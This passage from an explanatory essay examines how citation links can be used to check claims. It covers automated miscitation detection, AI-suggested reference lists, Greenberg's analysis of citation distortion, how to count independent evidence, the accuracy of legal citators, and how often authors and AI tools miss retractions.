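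A statement can also match its cited source and still be wrong, if the source misreports an earlier paper. Suppose paper B says that the injection helps people with severe arthritis and cites paper A, but A's patients all had mild arthritis. If the AI system repeats B's sentence and cites B, a checker will find the error only by reading A, because the sentence matches B.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning*, built a program called LAGMiD that takes this extra step. It works as follows:

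1. LAGMiD starts from a citing sentence and the paper it cites, then collects the works in that paper's reference list. It can go back further, but two levels worked best.
2. It ranks the works at each level by how similar their text is to the citing sentence and keeps the ten closest.
3. A language model checks each link in the chain, judging whether the citing text faithfully represents the work it cites. The model carries its findings forward from one link to the next.
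4. The model then writes an explanation and gives two scores from 0 to 1, one for how serious the miscitation is and one for its own confidence.
5. Because this is slow, Wu and colleagues train a graph neural network to imitate the language model's reasoning. Such a network represents each paper as a list of numbers and updates it using the papers it cites, so two rounds of updating correspond to two levels of the chain.
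6. During training, the network passes the fifth of citations it is least sure about to the language model. It learns from the model's verdict only if the model is confident and the verdict matches the known answer.

Once trained, the network runs on its own. It is about ten times as fast as a language model that reads only the cited source, and a hundred times as fast as one that follows the chain. This speed matters when checking an index with billions of links.

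Wu and colleagues tested LAGMiD and eight other programs on three sets of citations. In RED, people have marked real citations from journal articles as sound or faulty. SciFact contains the claims and abstracts that SCitance later built on. The third set is a computer science subset of S2ORC, a large collection of academic papers in English. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a program rates a randomly chosen miscitation as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound citation. Guessing would score 0.50.

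| Method | RED | SciFact | S2ORC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph networks (GCN, GLAD) | 0.76–0.78 | 0.60–0.62 | 0.70–0.79 |
| Small text models (RoBERTa, SciBERT) | 0.71–0.77 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.70–0.75 |
| Language models reading the source (GLM4-9B, Qwen3-8B) | 0.82–0.84 | 0.78–0.79 | 0.71–0.75 |
| Text and graph combined (AnomalyLLM, GuARD) | 0.90–0.91 | 0.79–0.80 | 0.75 |
| LAGMiD | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
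| *Citations in the test* | *50* | *150* | *712* |

On RED and SciFact, reading the source works better than using the graph networks, and combining the text with the graph works about as well as reading alone, or better. The graph networks also receive numerical summaries of the texts, so a program that had only the links would probably do worse than they do.

The chain explains only part of LAGMiD's lead, however. LAGMiD was trained on 175 labelled citations in RED, while Wu and colleagues gave the two language models only instructions. It is fairer to compare the same language model with and without the chain. The chain raised Qwen's AUC from 0.836 to 0.854 on RED and from 0.751 to 0.768 on S2ORC. Extending the chain to three levels lowered the score on RED to 0.847, and four levels lowered it to 0.822, below the score for reading the cited source alone. Each extra level brings in more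 papers that have little to do with the claim.

An AUC gain of 0.018 on 50 citations is very weak evidence that the chain helps. About 25 of the citations are miscitations, so moving a single one from the bottom of the ranking to the top would raise the AUC by about 0.04, more than twice the gain from the chain.

The chain seems to matter more inside the complete system. Without it, LAGMiD's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.93 on RED and from 0.81 to 0.75 on S2ORC. The S2ORC test is large enough to be informative, but Wu and colleagues created its miscitations artificially, by inserting references to collaborators' papers, papers from the same journal and papers from unrelated fields. Many of these would be easy to spot in a citation graph. An AI system that attributes the wrong result to the right paper makes a different kind of mistake, and only the much smaller RED and SciFact tests approximate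 it.

### AI references look normal in the graph

Any check that relies on the pattern of links faces a more basic objection. Language models have learned from millions of human reference lists, so the works they suggest may fit that pattern as well as a human author's choices would, whether or not those works support the statement.

*How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) tested the first half of this objection. The researchers gave GPT-4o, without search, the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of each of 10,000 papers and asked it to suggest as many references as the paper had. Only 43 per cent of the suggestions matched a record in SciSciNet, a large database of papers, though the matching was strict and probably missed some real papers.

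For each paper, the researchers drew a graph of the suggested works that existed and the links between them. They compared it with a graph of the paper's own references and with one made by shuffling references among papers in the same field. The graphs of AI suggestions and of the papers' own references were similar in the number of links, the typical distance between works and the tendency to form tight clusters. The shuffled graphs were much sparser.

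Only 8.78 per cent of the real works GPT-4o suggested were in the paper's own bibliography, so it had not simply memorised the lists. Over 60 per cent of its real suggestions were among the 1 per cent most cited in their field and year, more than twice the share among works cited by humans. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) offers an explanation. GPT-4.1 reproduced a paper's details more accurately the more citations the paper had, with a correlation of 0.75 between accuracy and the logarithm of the citation count. Much-cited papers presumably appear more often in the training text, so a model memorises them better.

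*Structurally Human, Semantically Biased* (Mobini, Holst and colleagues, 2026), a later study by several of the same researchers, tested whether a program could still tell the lists apart. The researchers trained classifiers on about 9,200 papers for which GPT-4o had suggested at least one real work. Some classifiers used only measures of graph structure, such as how many links each work had and how tightly the works clustered. Others used embeddings, which are numbers that represent the meaning of the titles. Random guessing would be right half the time.

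| What the classifier saw | AI or human list? | AI or shuffled list? |
|---|---|---|
| Graph structure (random forest) | 61% | 93% |
| Graph structure (graph neural networks) | 52–58% | about 89% |
| Meaning of titles (random forest) | 83% | 95% |
| Meaning of titles and links (graph neural networks) | 93–94% | 95–97% |

Classifiers can easily tell an AI list from a shuffled one by its structure, but they can hardly tell it from a human one without using the meaning of the titles. When Mobini and colleagues replaced the embeddings with random numbers, accuracy fell to chance, so the classifiers must have been using real differences in subject matter or wording. Results were similar for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the random forest was less accurate, at about 77 per cent.

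The suggested works' human authors made the links among them, so any set of well-known papers on one topic will have a realistic graph, whoever chooses them. The graphs also excluded the invented works. Both experiments tested models without search, so the results may not carry over to systems that find their sources on the web.

The experiments also don't measure error. GPT-4o had to suggest relevant works rather than find support for a particular sentence, and a suggestion may be excellent even if the original authors didn't cite it. Likewise, a classifier that recognises an AI-written reference list from its titles doesn't test whether the references are right.

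Tests of citations to real papers support the other half of the objection. In *MagTrace* (2026), a study of AI systems that look up the magnetic properties of materials, the model working from memory gave 122 citations to real papers with a readable abstract. In 21 of these (17 per cent), the abstract contradicted the claim. With search, the share fell to between 5 and 7 per cent. A paper on the right material would probably couple well with other papers on that material, whatever magnetic order it reports. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of open biomedical questions, nearly every work the AI systems cited existed, but 15.9 per cent of the real ones did not support the claim.

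The objection also weakens the comparison with citing sentences, because a language model may have learned its statement about paper A from them. If most authors misquote A and the model repeats what they write, their agreement with the model is not independent evidence for the statement. The comparison is more informative when the AI system demonstrably took its statement from A's text rather than from the citing sentences.

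### Errors that reading the source doesn't reveal

Links are a poor substitute for reading the source when checking for most miscitations. Li and colleagues sort miscitations into five kinds, and a careful reader can find three of them by comparing the statement with the source. The statement may distort what the source reports, apply it to the wrong patients, or overstate the evidence. A fourth kind is a reference that nobody can trace.

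The remaining kind is a source that contains the claim but shouldn't serve as evidence at all. It may be a review that the AI system presents as primary evidence, or a paper that later work has superseded. Following paper B's references leads to the trial behind its recommendation, and may show that B described the patients wrongly, which a reader couldn't tell from B alone.

Links to later papers can reveal that a faithful report of one study is misleading about the treatment it tested. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026), a language model judged each scientific claim from a single abstract chosen by experts. Its verdicts matched the consensus of the field only 60.3 per cent of the time, which suggests how much a single source can leave out. Some of the mismatches may be the model's own mistakes, but others would be expected when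 a consensus depends on several papers. In one group of claims, about which proteins switch which genes on or off, a claim counted as supported only if at least five papers agreed.

Co-citation can also show that an AI system left out a relevant paper, even though it doesn't show whether a paper supports a claim. If most reviews that cite paper A also cite paper C, and the AI system cites only A, the person with the painful knee has a good reason to look up C, which was published too late for A to cite.

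## How much does it add that many papers make the same claim?

Suppose the AI system tells the person with the painful knee that the injection eases pain for six months, and cites five papers. She opens all five and finds the same figure in each. Four of them may have taken the figure from the fifth, so the five together may be weaker evidence than they look.

### Five findings, or one finding five times

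Say that before she sees any evidence, the odds that the injection works are 1 to 4, which is a chance of 20 per cent. Say also that a trial reports relief 75 per cent of the time if the injection works and 25 per cent of the time if it doesn't. A report of relief is then three times as likely if the injection works, so it multiplies the odds by 3. After n independent findings the odds are

(1/4) × 3ⁿ.

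| Independent findings | Odds | Chance that the injection works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| 2 | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| 3 | 27 to 4 | 87% |
| 4 | 81 to 4 | 95% |
| 5 | 243 to 4 | 98% |

The chance that the claim is true is 98 per cent if each of the five papers reports its own trial, but it stays at 43 per cent if four of them repeat the first. Further repetitions don't raise it, because later authors would repeat the trial's result just as readily if it were a fluke. An author who examined the trial closely before citing it does add some evidence, since she might have rejected it. But a citation index doesn't show which authors did that, and many copy their references from other papers.

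Citing papers depend on one another. *Relational hyperevent models for the coevolution of coauthoring and citation networks*, a statistical study from 2023, found that references "come in packages", because a paper's references overlap with those of the works it cites. If five papers all cite paper A, some of those citations may therefore come from the reference lists of the others.

### How a belief about a muscle disease grew

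Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one such belief through the medical literature. Beta amyloid is a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Many researchers believed that muscle fibres produce it in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, and that it injures the fibres. At least 200 articles had stated this, and the belief guided research and treatment trials.

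Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard Medical School, searched PubMed for every English-language paper that might mention beta amyloid or two related molecules together with muscle disease, and found 766. He read them and found that 242 contained statements on whether the molecules are abnormally present in patients' muscle fibres. He recorded each statement and only the references attached to it, which produced a claim-specific citation network with 675 citations. He classified 636 of them as supportive, 18 as neutral and 21 as critical. A second investigator checked the extraction for 17 per cent of the papers, including all those with primary data.

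Very few of the papers contained evidence. Greenberg compared four with data that supported the claim and six with data that weakened or contradicted it. All four supportive papers came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. Three of the critical papers came from independent laboratories. Among 35 patients, these laboratories found no affected fibres in 28 and five or fewer in the other seven, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres. Two more critical papers, from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, showed that two of the molecules also appear in regenerating muscle in other diseases.

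Later authors rarely cited the critical data. The four supportive papers received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to these ten papers, and the six critical ones received the other 6 per cent. Greenberg calls this citation bias. One critical paper's own authors never cited its data, though they cited other primary data on beta amyloid 104 times. Researchers who built animal and cell models of the disease particularly needed the claim to be true, and 31 of their 32 citations to primary data went to the four supportive papers.

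His second term, amplification, means that a belief spreads through citations to papers that have no data on it. He measured it by counting citation paths, or chains of citations from one paper to the next. The four knee papers from the start have five links but nine paths, because D cites C, which cites B, which cites A, and every stretch of that chain also counts as a path. A single new link can therefore add many paths. Between 1996 and 2007, the supportive citations in Greenberg's network grew sevenfold, while the supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view had 28 paths. Four reviews by one research group, none with new data, lay on 95 per cent of all paths.

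The third distortion is invention, in which authors credit a source with something it doesn't contain. One critical paper had found no beta amyloid or related protein in three of five patients, and only a "few fibres" with it in the other two. Three later papers cited this as confirmation, and over ten years those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive paths. Some early papers suggested that beta amyloid might build up before other damage appears, and later ones cited them as having shown it. Of 37 citations for that idea, nine led to papers with no statement about it. Seven papers also cited conference abstracts as though they were full articles.

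Greenberg also simulated a literature in which every supportive statement acknowledged the critical data as well. Five of the six critical papers then became authorities, as judged by a method similar to the one search engines use to rank web pages. I don't think this adds much, because giving a paper more citations will usually raise its rank. His check of grant applications is more informative. He obtained nine funded proposals from the National Institutes of Health that relied on the belief, and eight of them contained citation bias or invention.

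None of this shows that the belief is false, and Greenberg did no experiments to test it. Some of the bias may be innocent. He notes that a negative result leaves its authors with little more to write about, and that many researchers may never have heard of the critical papers, because no review mentioned them. The odds from the knee example show how much the counting matters. Treating the four supportive papers as independent findings raises the chance that the belief is true from 20 to 95 per cent, while counting their laboratory once raises it only to 43 per cent. If a negative finding divides the odds by 3, the negative findings from the three independent laboratories then lower the chance to 3 per cent.

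In 1955 Garfield hoped that an index would help readers find such criticism. He later forwarded Greenberg's abstract to a mailing list within days of its publication. An ordinary index would not have been enough, because Greenberg had to read the papers to learn which references concerned the claim and which papers had data.

He studied only one belief, and chose it for its importance, so his figures don't show how common the problem is. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar analysis of 51 studies of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Their authors cited one another heavily, but an article that questioned whether the surgery works received only two citations.

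A short letter from 1980 reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients treated with opioids. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) reports that more than 600 publications had cited the letter by 2017, and that fewer than a fifth of them acknowledged the hospital setting. Authors used it as evidence that opioid prescriptions were safe, and the resulting belief played a part in the opioid epidemic. All those citations rested on one observation about a different group of patients.

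Most repetition does far less damage. Chen and colleagues compared about 50,000 pairs of papers that cited the same claim from the same source. In each pair, one paper also cited an intermediary that had cited the source earlier. The papers that cited an intermediary described the claim less faithfully, but only by 0.06 points on a scale from 1 to 5. A typical copied claim is therefore nearly as accurate as one taken directly from the source, though it adds no new evidence.

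### Using links to measure independence

The links that reveal copying can also show that papers are independent. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) tested whether independent papers are more likely to be right. They compared 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a human gene with results from LINCS L1000, a large programme of robot-run experiments. A claim counted as replicated if the gene's activity changed in the claimed direction in the experiments, so guessing would succeed about half the time.

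The table covers the claims for which the robots found a consistent effect, grouped by their support in the literature.

| Support in the literature | Supporting papers, on average | Replication above chance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | about 1 | 19% (17–21%) |
| Moderate | about 2 | 16% (10–23%) |
| High | 3.3 | 35% (20–50%) |
| Very high | 6.9 | 46% (22–74%) |

These are relative increases. In the first row, about 60 per cent of claims replicated, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. So more papers help, though a second paper made no visible difference.

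Danchev and colleagues next took 2,493 claims with support from several papers and gave each an independence score. For every pair of papers, they divided the number of shared authors by the number of different authors in the two teams together. With n papers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the score is

independence = 1 − (sum of the overlaps) / (number of pairs).

Suppose three papers support a claim. Two have teams of four and five people, and three people are on both teams, so their overlap is 3/6, or 0.5. The third team has no members in common with the others. The score is 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83. The researchers calculated similar scores for shared methods and shared references. They also measured centralisation, which is high when a few people write most of the papers on a claim.

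The odds of replication were 6.3 times as high for the most independent claims in the sample as for the least independent when independence was measured by authors or by methods, and 5.5 times as high when it was measured by references. The odds were almost two thirds lower for the most centralised claims than for the least centralised. These effects overlap because people who work together tend to use the same methods and read the same papers. When the model included all the factors together, centralisation and the amount of support accounted for most of the other effects.

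Widely supported claims were about 45 per cent more likely to replicate if they came from a decentralised community than from a centralised one. A widely supported claim that only a centralised community had studied was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper. This resembles the odds example, where five papers that share one finding count as one.

Agreement among colleagues is also less informative because they nearly always agree. Two papers on the same claim agreed 98.9 per cent of the time if they shared an author, and 88.9 per cent if they didn't. Liang, Marriott and Purchase (2026), in *Replication Studies*, report a similar gap for research on charts and other data displays. Among 86 replications, independent teams got results inconsistent with the original 23.3 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for teams that included an original author. Original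 authors may be better at repeating their own experiment, so bias may not explain the whole gap.

The drug study can't show that independence makes findings more reliable. Many teams will publish agreeing papers about a strong effect that appears in every laboratory, while outsiders who fail to find a weak effect may publish nothing. Danchev and colleagues partly addressed this problem by adjusting for how much each effect varied between experimental conditions.

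### Later tests

Amaral's *A cautionary tale from the machine scientist* discusses a 2022 follow-up by Belikov, Rzhetsky and Evans. They used two programs, each of which extracted claims about how one gene affects another from the abstracts of about 200,000 papers, and again compared the claims with the robots' results. Their model estimated how reliable each claim was from features such as the number of separate research communities behind it. It then combined the claims by Bayes' rule, much as in the odds example, but gave more weight to those it rated as more reliable.

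When an effect existed, the model predicted fairly well whether a published claim had its direction right (AUC 0.77 for one program's claims and 0.74 for the other's). Claims were more often wrong if their support came from overlapping authors and institutions, or mostly from one community. But the model could barely predict whether an effect existed at all (AUC 0.58 and 0.54). The person with the painful knee mainly wants to know whether the injection has any effect, which is the harder question. Journal and institutional prestige didn't help either, although claims from prominent journals had replicated somewhat more often in the earlier study.

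Amaral concludes that adding up positive and negative evidence isn't enough, because social factors influence which claims scientists test and which results they publish. The two studies themselves should count as less than two independent findings, because they share two authors and use the same robot experiments.

Evans also co-wrote a third paper, *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (Kang, Danziger and colleagues, 2023), which followed 28,504 subfields of biomedicine. The odds of a sudden collapse in attention were 74 per cent higher for subfields cited mostly by scientists close to their authors in the network of collaborations than for subfields cited from further away (comparing one standard deviation below the average spread with one above). A collapse in attention doesn't show that a subfield's claims were false, though, because true ideas can also go out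 of fashion.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) examined finance papers that reuse the same natural experiments, which are events such as a rule change that affects some companies and not others. Between 18 and 87 papers used each experiment. On average, claims from the most heavily reused experiments were no less robust than claims from the others. But among claims from the same experiment, those with fewer papers before them were more robust.

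Attempts to predict replication more generally have also had mixed results. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* describes three AI systems that used different methods, including reasoning over a network of linked facts. None could distinguish claims that replicate from claims that don't. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes reliable research, then held a public contest. Its *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* shows that 8 of 15 teams did better than an uninformed guess on 41 health claims. The claims the teams rated highest replicated 61 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for those they rated lowest. The contest didn't test links separately, so we can't tell whether they helped. The evidence for using link structure to predict which findings will replicate still comes largely from gene biology.

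### Counting the evidence by hand

A reader can apply the same principle without a model. The steps are:

1. In each paper, find the sentence that makes the claim and check whether the authors base it on their own data.
2. If they don't, follow the reference attached to that sentence, and repeat until you reach data or the chain stops.
3. Merge the papers that lead to the same data, then merge those whose data come from the same patients or the same authors.
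4. Use the citation index to look for evidence against the claim, and treat it in the same way.
5. Count the groups on each side.

Suppose the AI system's five papers on the injection turn out as follows.

| Paper | Where its six months come from | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Paper A | Its own trial | 1 |
| A review | Paper A | 1 |
| A treatment guideline | The review | 1 |
| A later report by A's authors | The same patients as in A | 1 |
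| A trial by another team | New patients | 2 |

The five papers contain two findings, so the chance that the injection works is 69 per cent, where five findings would have given 98. Paper C, the larger trial that found no relief, forms a group on the other side. With s groups for the claim and c against, the odds are

(1/4) × 3^(s − c),

which brings the chance back to 43 per cent. Even this is generous, because the formula gives paper C no extra weight for its size.

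Step 3 needs some judgement. If A's authors had run a second trial on new patients, merging the two trials would discard evidence, but counting them separately would ignore that the same people ran both, with shared methods and hopes. The reader can calculate it both ways. If there are no other trials, the answer lies between 43 and 69 per cent, and a decision that depends on where in that range it falls needs better evidence.

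A chain may also end in a review that gives no reference for the claim, or in a paper that never mentions it. Such a chain adds nothing to the count, but it isn't evidence against the claim either, since the missing trial may exist. An abstract is a weaker end point than a full paper because it leaves out most of the methods and data.

*Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* concerns authors who take their account of a paper from an intermediary but cite only the original, which makes the citation chain look shorter than it was. A reader who follows the reference reaches the right data and puts the citing paper in the right group, but may wrongly take its description as a separate reading of the original.

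Shared data can be harder to spot than shared authors. Two teams that analyse the same public records may have no members in common and never cite each other, so the reader has to compare where and when the data come from. Separate data can also share a flaw. Kang and colleagues mention the widespread use of contaminated or misidentified cell lines, which could mislead many laboratories in the same way, and merging papers that share authors or patients would not reveal this problem.

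Tracing can't recover results that nobody published. In the drug study, 93 per cent of published findings agreed on the direction of an effect, but only 41 per cent of the effects were consistent across the robots' experiments. The two figures measure different things, but Danchev and colleagues suspect that scientists often don't publish contradictory results. If two unpublished trials of the injection had found no relief, they would offset two of the published findings.

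The work is also slow. Programs such as LAGMiD can follow chains of references, but the references that matter have to be identified first. In *The backbone of science*, Jeong, Marinelli and colleagues (2026) used a language model to pick out the works that a paper had really built on. The model kept roughly a fifth of the references, but when two similar prompts were compared, only about 30 per cent of the references selected by either prompt were selected by both. *Micropublications* proposes a format in which authors would cite individual claims and connect them to the underlying data and methods, which would make tracing much easier if authors adopted it.

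Of the drug claims, 89 per cent had support from only one published finding. The reader can't learn anything about such a claim from counting papers, and has to judge how well the researchers did that one study.

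## Do citation links show that a source has been refuted or retracted?

Lawyers can often learn from Shepard's Citations, a legal citation index, that a later court has rejected a decision, because an editor has read the later case and labelled the link. Garfield modelled his science citation index on Shepard's but left out the labels, so its readers have to recognise criticism for themselves.

### How a lawyer reads the labels

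In an example from Weinstock, seven later decisions cite an imaginary Massachusetts case, and three of those citations have a letter code. Without the codes, the case would look like a well-used precedent, but the letter "o", for "overruled", shows that a lawyer shouldn't rely on it.

Lawyers call these indexes citators, and today's citators use many more labels. *Validate Your Authority*, a test of AI models on this task, sorts the negative and neutral labels into five groups.

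| Group | What the later court did |
|---|---|
| Invalidated | Overruled or reversed the decision, or noted that another court had |
| Criticised or questioned | Found fault with its reasoning |
| Limited or distinguished | Declined to apply it, often because the facts differed |
| Conflict noted | Pointed out that courts disagree |
| Neutral | Cited it without any of these |

Other labels are positive, such as "followed". Colours summarise the labels for a whole case. In Shepard's, which LexisNexis publishes, red means a case is no longer good law, and green means later courts treated it favourably. KeyCite, Westlaw's citator, has a red flag, and a yellow one for milder negative treatment.

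The lawyer still has to read the later cases. Vanderbilt University Library warns students that a court may have rejected a decision on a different issue from the one they are researching. For example, a decision could lose its authority on a point of evidence but keep it on damages.

### How often the labels are wrong

In 2018 Paul Hellyer, a law librarian at William & Mary, tested three citators: Shepard's, KeyCite and Bloomberg Law's BCite. He took 357 links that at least one of them had labelled negative and read the opinions himself. According to LegalTech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026), Shepard's missed the negative treatment or described it wrongly in 33 per cent of these links, KeyCite in 38 per cent and BCite in 72 per cent.

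All three citators agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 of the 357 links, or 15 per cent. According to a review of the study on Jotwell, a legal scholarship site, they agreed on the type of negative treatment in about 11 per cent. Some of the disagreement came from false alarms, and BCite's many failures made agreement among all three unlikely. But every citator made serious errors. The US Supreme Court later overruled four cases in the sample, and each citator labelled at least one of them as something other than overruled, with one citator doing so for three of the four.

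Hellyer's method could not detect negative treatment that all three citators had missed, so the true failure rates may be higher. Checking two citators reduces the failure rate. If Shepard's and KeyCite failed independently, both would fail on about 13 per cent of the links (0.33 × 0.38). The real figure is probably higher, since a confusing opinion is likely to mislead both sets of editors.

Newer comparisons are less informative. LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal™ vs. Westlaw® KeyCite®* (2026) compares the two citators on 1,000 cases. Shepard's gave 2.6 per cent of them a red signal and KeyCite 2.4 per cent. These totals don't show whether both flagged the same cases, and LexisNexis did not check whether the flags were right.

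John Rizner, who led the development of a competing citator at the company Filevine, compared Westlaw's and Lexis's results for a single case. Westlaw listed 28 reported opinions that treated the case negatively, and Lexis listed 13. He put the overlap at 41 per cent. If that is the share of all the opinions found, the two lists had 12 in common, and Westlaw would have found all but one of the opinions on the Lexis list, plus 16 others.

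### Can AI models apply the labels?

Citators are expensive because publishers employ lawyers to read the thousands of decisions that American courts issue each day. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, tested whether language models could do the labelling, using 239 of Hellyer's links. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose an acceptable group 79.1 per cent of the time. A program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65 per cent, because 156 of the links belonged to that group. Gemini also missed 9 of the 30 invalidated decisions.

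Some of the model's errors were debatable. One court complained of a rule's "unintended and inequitable results" and refused to follow it. The model labelled this "criticised" and Hellyer labelled it "not followed", but both labels are defensible. Other errors were plain mistakes. When a court corrected a claimant's overbroad reading of an earlier case, the model classified the correction as a limit on the case itself.

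Overruling should be easier to recognise, since the court usually announces it. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave five models the full text of Supreme Court decisions that overruled earlier ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best at naming the overruled cases, giving a complete answer 73 per cent of the time. When asked whether the court had overruled a named earlier case, GPT-5 correctly answered yes for 178 of 236 pairs of cases and wrongly answered no for 55.

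Showing the model only the relevant passage may help. *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* (Gao, 2025) describes a test by the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes court records. A program located each citation and gave the model the six sentences on either side. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found more than 90 per cent of the overrulings, but at least a fifth of those it reported were false. Much stronger models released since then may well do better on all three tests.

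Even if every citation were labeled correctly, the labels would cover only pairs of cases in which one cites the other. Rizner gives the example of two contradictory decisions, from 1985 and 2005, neither of which cites the other. A list of citation links cannot reveal such a conflict, so Filevine's citator also searches for similar reasoning.

### Links without labels

Labelling scientific references by hand would be a much larger job. Garfield estimated in 1955 that an index of science might have to be 50 to 100 times the size of Shepard's. The company scite now labels them with software. The software extracts citing sentences from the full text of papers, and a language model classifies each one as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or only mentioning it. A sentence counts as supporting or contrasting only if it offers evidence. Among the knee papers, paper C's sentence about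 paper A should count as contrasting, because C's patients had no relief. Paper B's recommendation should count as a mention.

Nicholson and colleagues (2021), who developed scite, reported that about 93 per cent of citing sentences were mentions, 6.5 per cent were supporting and 0.8 per cent were contrasting. Such a rare label is hard to apply reliably. Even if a classifier found 90 per cent of the contrasting sentences and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the rest, most of its flags would be wrong. A reader therefore needs to check the citing paper to confirm that it contradicts the source.

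In *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature* (2021), Lamers and colleagues used a simpler method on millions of articles published by Elsevier. They searched citing sentences for phrases that signal disagreement, such as forms of "contradict" and "controversy" near words like "results", and kept the searches that were accurate when people checked samples. About 0.3 per cent of the citing sentences matched, ranging from 0.06 per cent in mathematics and computer science to 0.61 per cent in the social sciences and humanities.

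These figures are much lower than some of the earlier ones, mainly because researchers define disagreement differently.

| Study | What counts as disagreement | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Moravcsik and Murugesan | A reference in a physics article that the researchers judged negative | 14% |
| Ding and colleagues | A claim that criticises the cited work | 9% |
| Greenberg | A citation critical of one belief about a muscle disease | 3% |
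| Brooks | A reference that its own author called negative | 2% |
| Nicholson and colleagues | A sentence that software classed as contrasting | 0.8% |
| Lamers and colleagues | A sentence with one of the chosen phrases | 0.3% |

Ding and colleagues count a remark that a program runs slowly as criticism, but such a remark contains no contrary evidence and probably none of the phrases that Lamers and colleagues searched for. Their search also missed polite disagreement in other words, but it included sentences reporting that earlier studies contradict one another, even if the citing author takes no side. The fields differ too, so the table can't show which share is right. For someone checking a claim, it is more useful to count only later papers with evidence against the particular finding.

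### After a failed replication

Citations to a finding often don't show that other researchers have tried and failed to reproduce it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined papers that three large projects in psychology, economics and general science journals had tried to replicate. The papers that failed to replicate had received more citations than those that replicated, and the gap did not close after the failures became public. Only 12 per cent of the later citations to a failed finding acknowledged the failure.

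The headline result is the less secure of the two, because the three projects covered fewer than 150 papers and citation counts are so uneven that a few famous papers can shift an average considerably. A difference between two groups of papers also doesn't show that weak findings attract citations, since surprising results may be both more popular and more often wrong.

There is better evidence that cit

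ations do not correct for failed replications. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) followed 98 psychology articles from 2008 whose replications appeared in 2015. A failed replication reduced citations by 5 to 9 per cent compared with a successful one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Fewer than 3 per cent of the articles that cited an original study also cited the attempt to replicate it. Some authors may have known of a failed replication and found it unconvincing, but readers of their papers would not learn that it had happened.

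### After a retraction

Retraction, in which a journal formally withdraws a paper and publishes a notice, is the nearest thing in science to the label "overruled". Authors often continue to cite retracted papers anyway. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, randomly sampled papers retracted at least two years earlier and found 397 of them in OpenAlex. Of these, 212 (53 per cent) were cited by at least one work published a year or more after the retraction.

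Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued Use of Retracted Papers*, examined more than 13,000 passages in biomedical papers that cited a retracted work after its retraction. Only 5.4 per cent acknowledged the retraction. Gracia had an AI model read a much smaller set of citations. None of the 24 it could confirm mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results. Gracia treats these as individual cases because publishers' websites blocked many of the checks. They are compatible with the larger study, since at a rate of 5.4 per cent, a set of 24 citations would include no acknowledgement about a quarter of the time.

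The index records retractions much more reliably than citing authors do. OpenAlex marked 392 of Gracia's 397 papers as retracted. The mark is on the paper's own record, so a reader who looks up the paper can find it even if no citing author mentions the retraction.

A retraction doesn't always mean that the findings are false. Among about 12,650 retracted papers that Gracia matched to their notices, 27 per cent of the notices gave errors or unreliable results as a reason, 7 per cent falsified or fabricated data, 11 per cent plagiarism and 10 per cent duplicate publication. A plagiarised result may still be sound, although the reader should cite the original work. If paper A turned out to be a duplicate, its finding of six months of relief would still need to be addressed.

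### Do AI systems notice retractions?

Many retracted papers appear in the training data of language models without any notice of the retraction. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training models, contains about 12,200 retracted ones. For 79 per cent of a sample of these, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. The models had no web access, but each had training data from at least nine months after the last retraction. They classified 82 to 88 per cent of the papers as not retracted. Their explanations often cited the lack of any mention of a retraction in the abstract, so the models had apparently just searched the text they were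 given. When they did identify a retraction, they usually got the details wrong.

There were only 28 false alarms among nearly 49,000 usable answers about other papers, so a "yes" from one of these models is worth following up. But a "no" is very weak evidence that a paper is sound, because the models answered "no" almost as often for retracted papers as for sound ones.

Web access should help AI tools identify retracted papers, since retraction notices are public. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025. For each of 15 retracted papers, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 answered all five questions correctly for eight papers and Claude for seven.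 SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are marketed as research tools, did not answer all five correctly for any paper.

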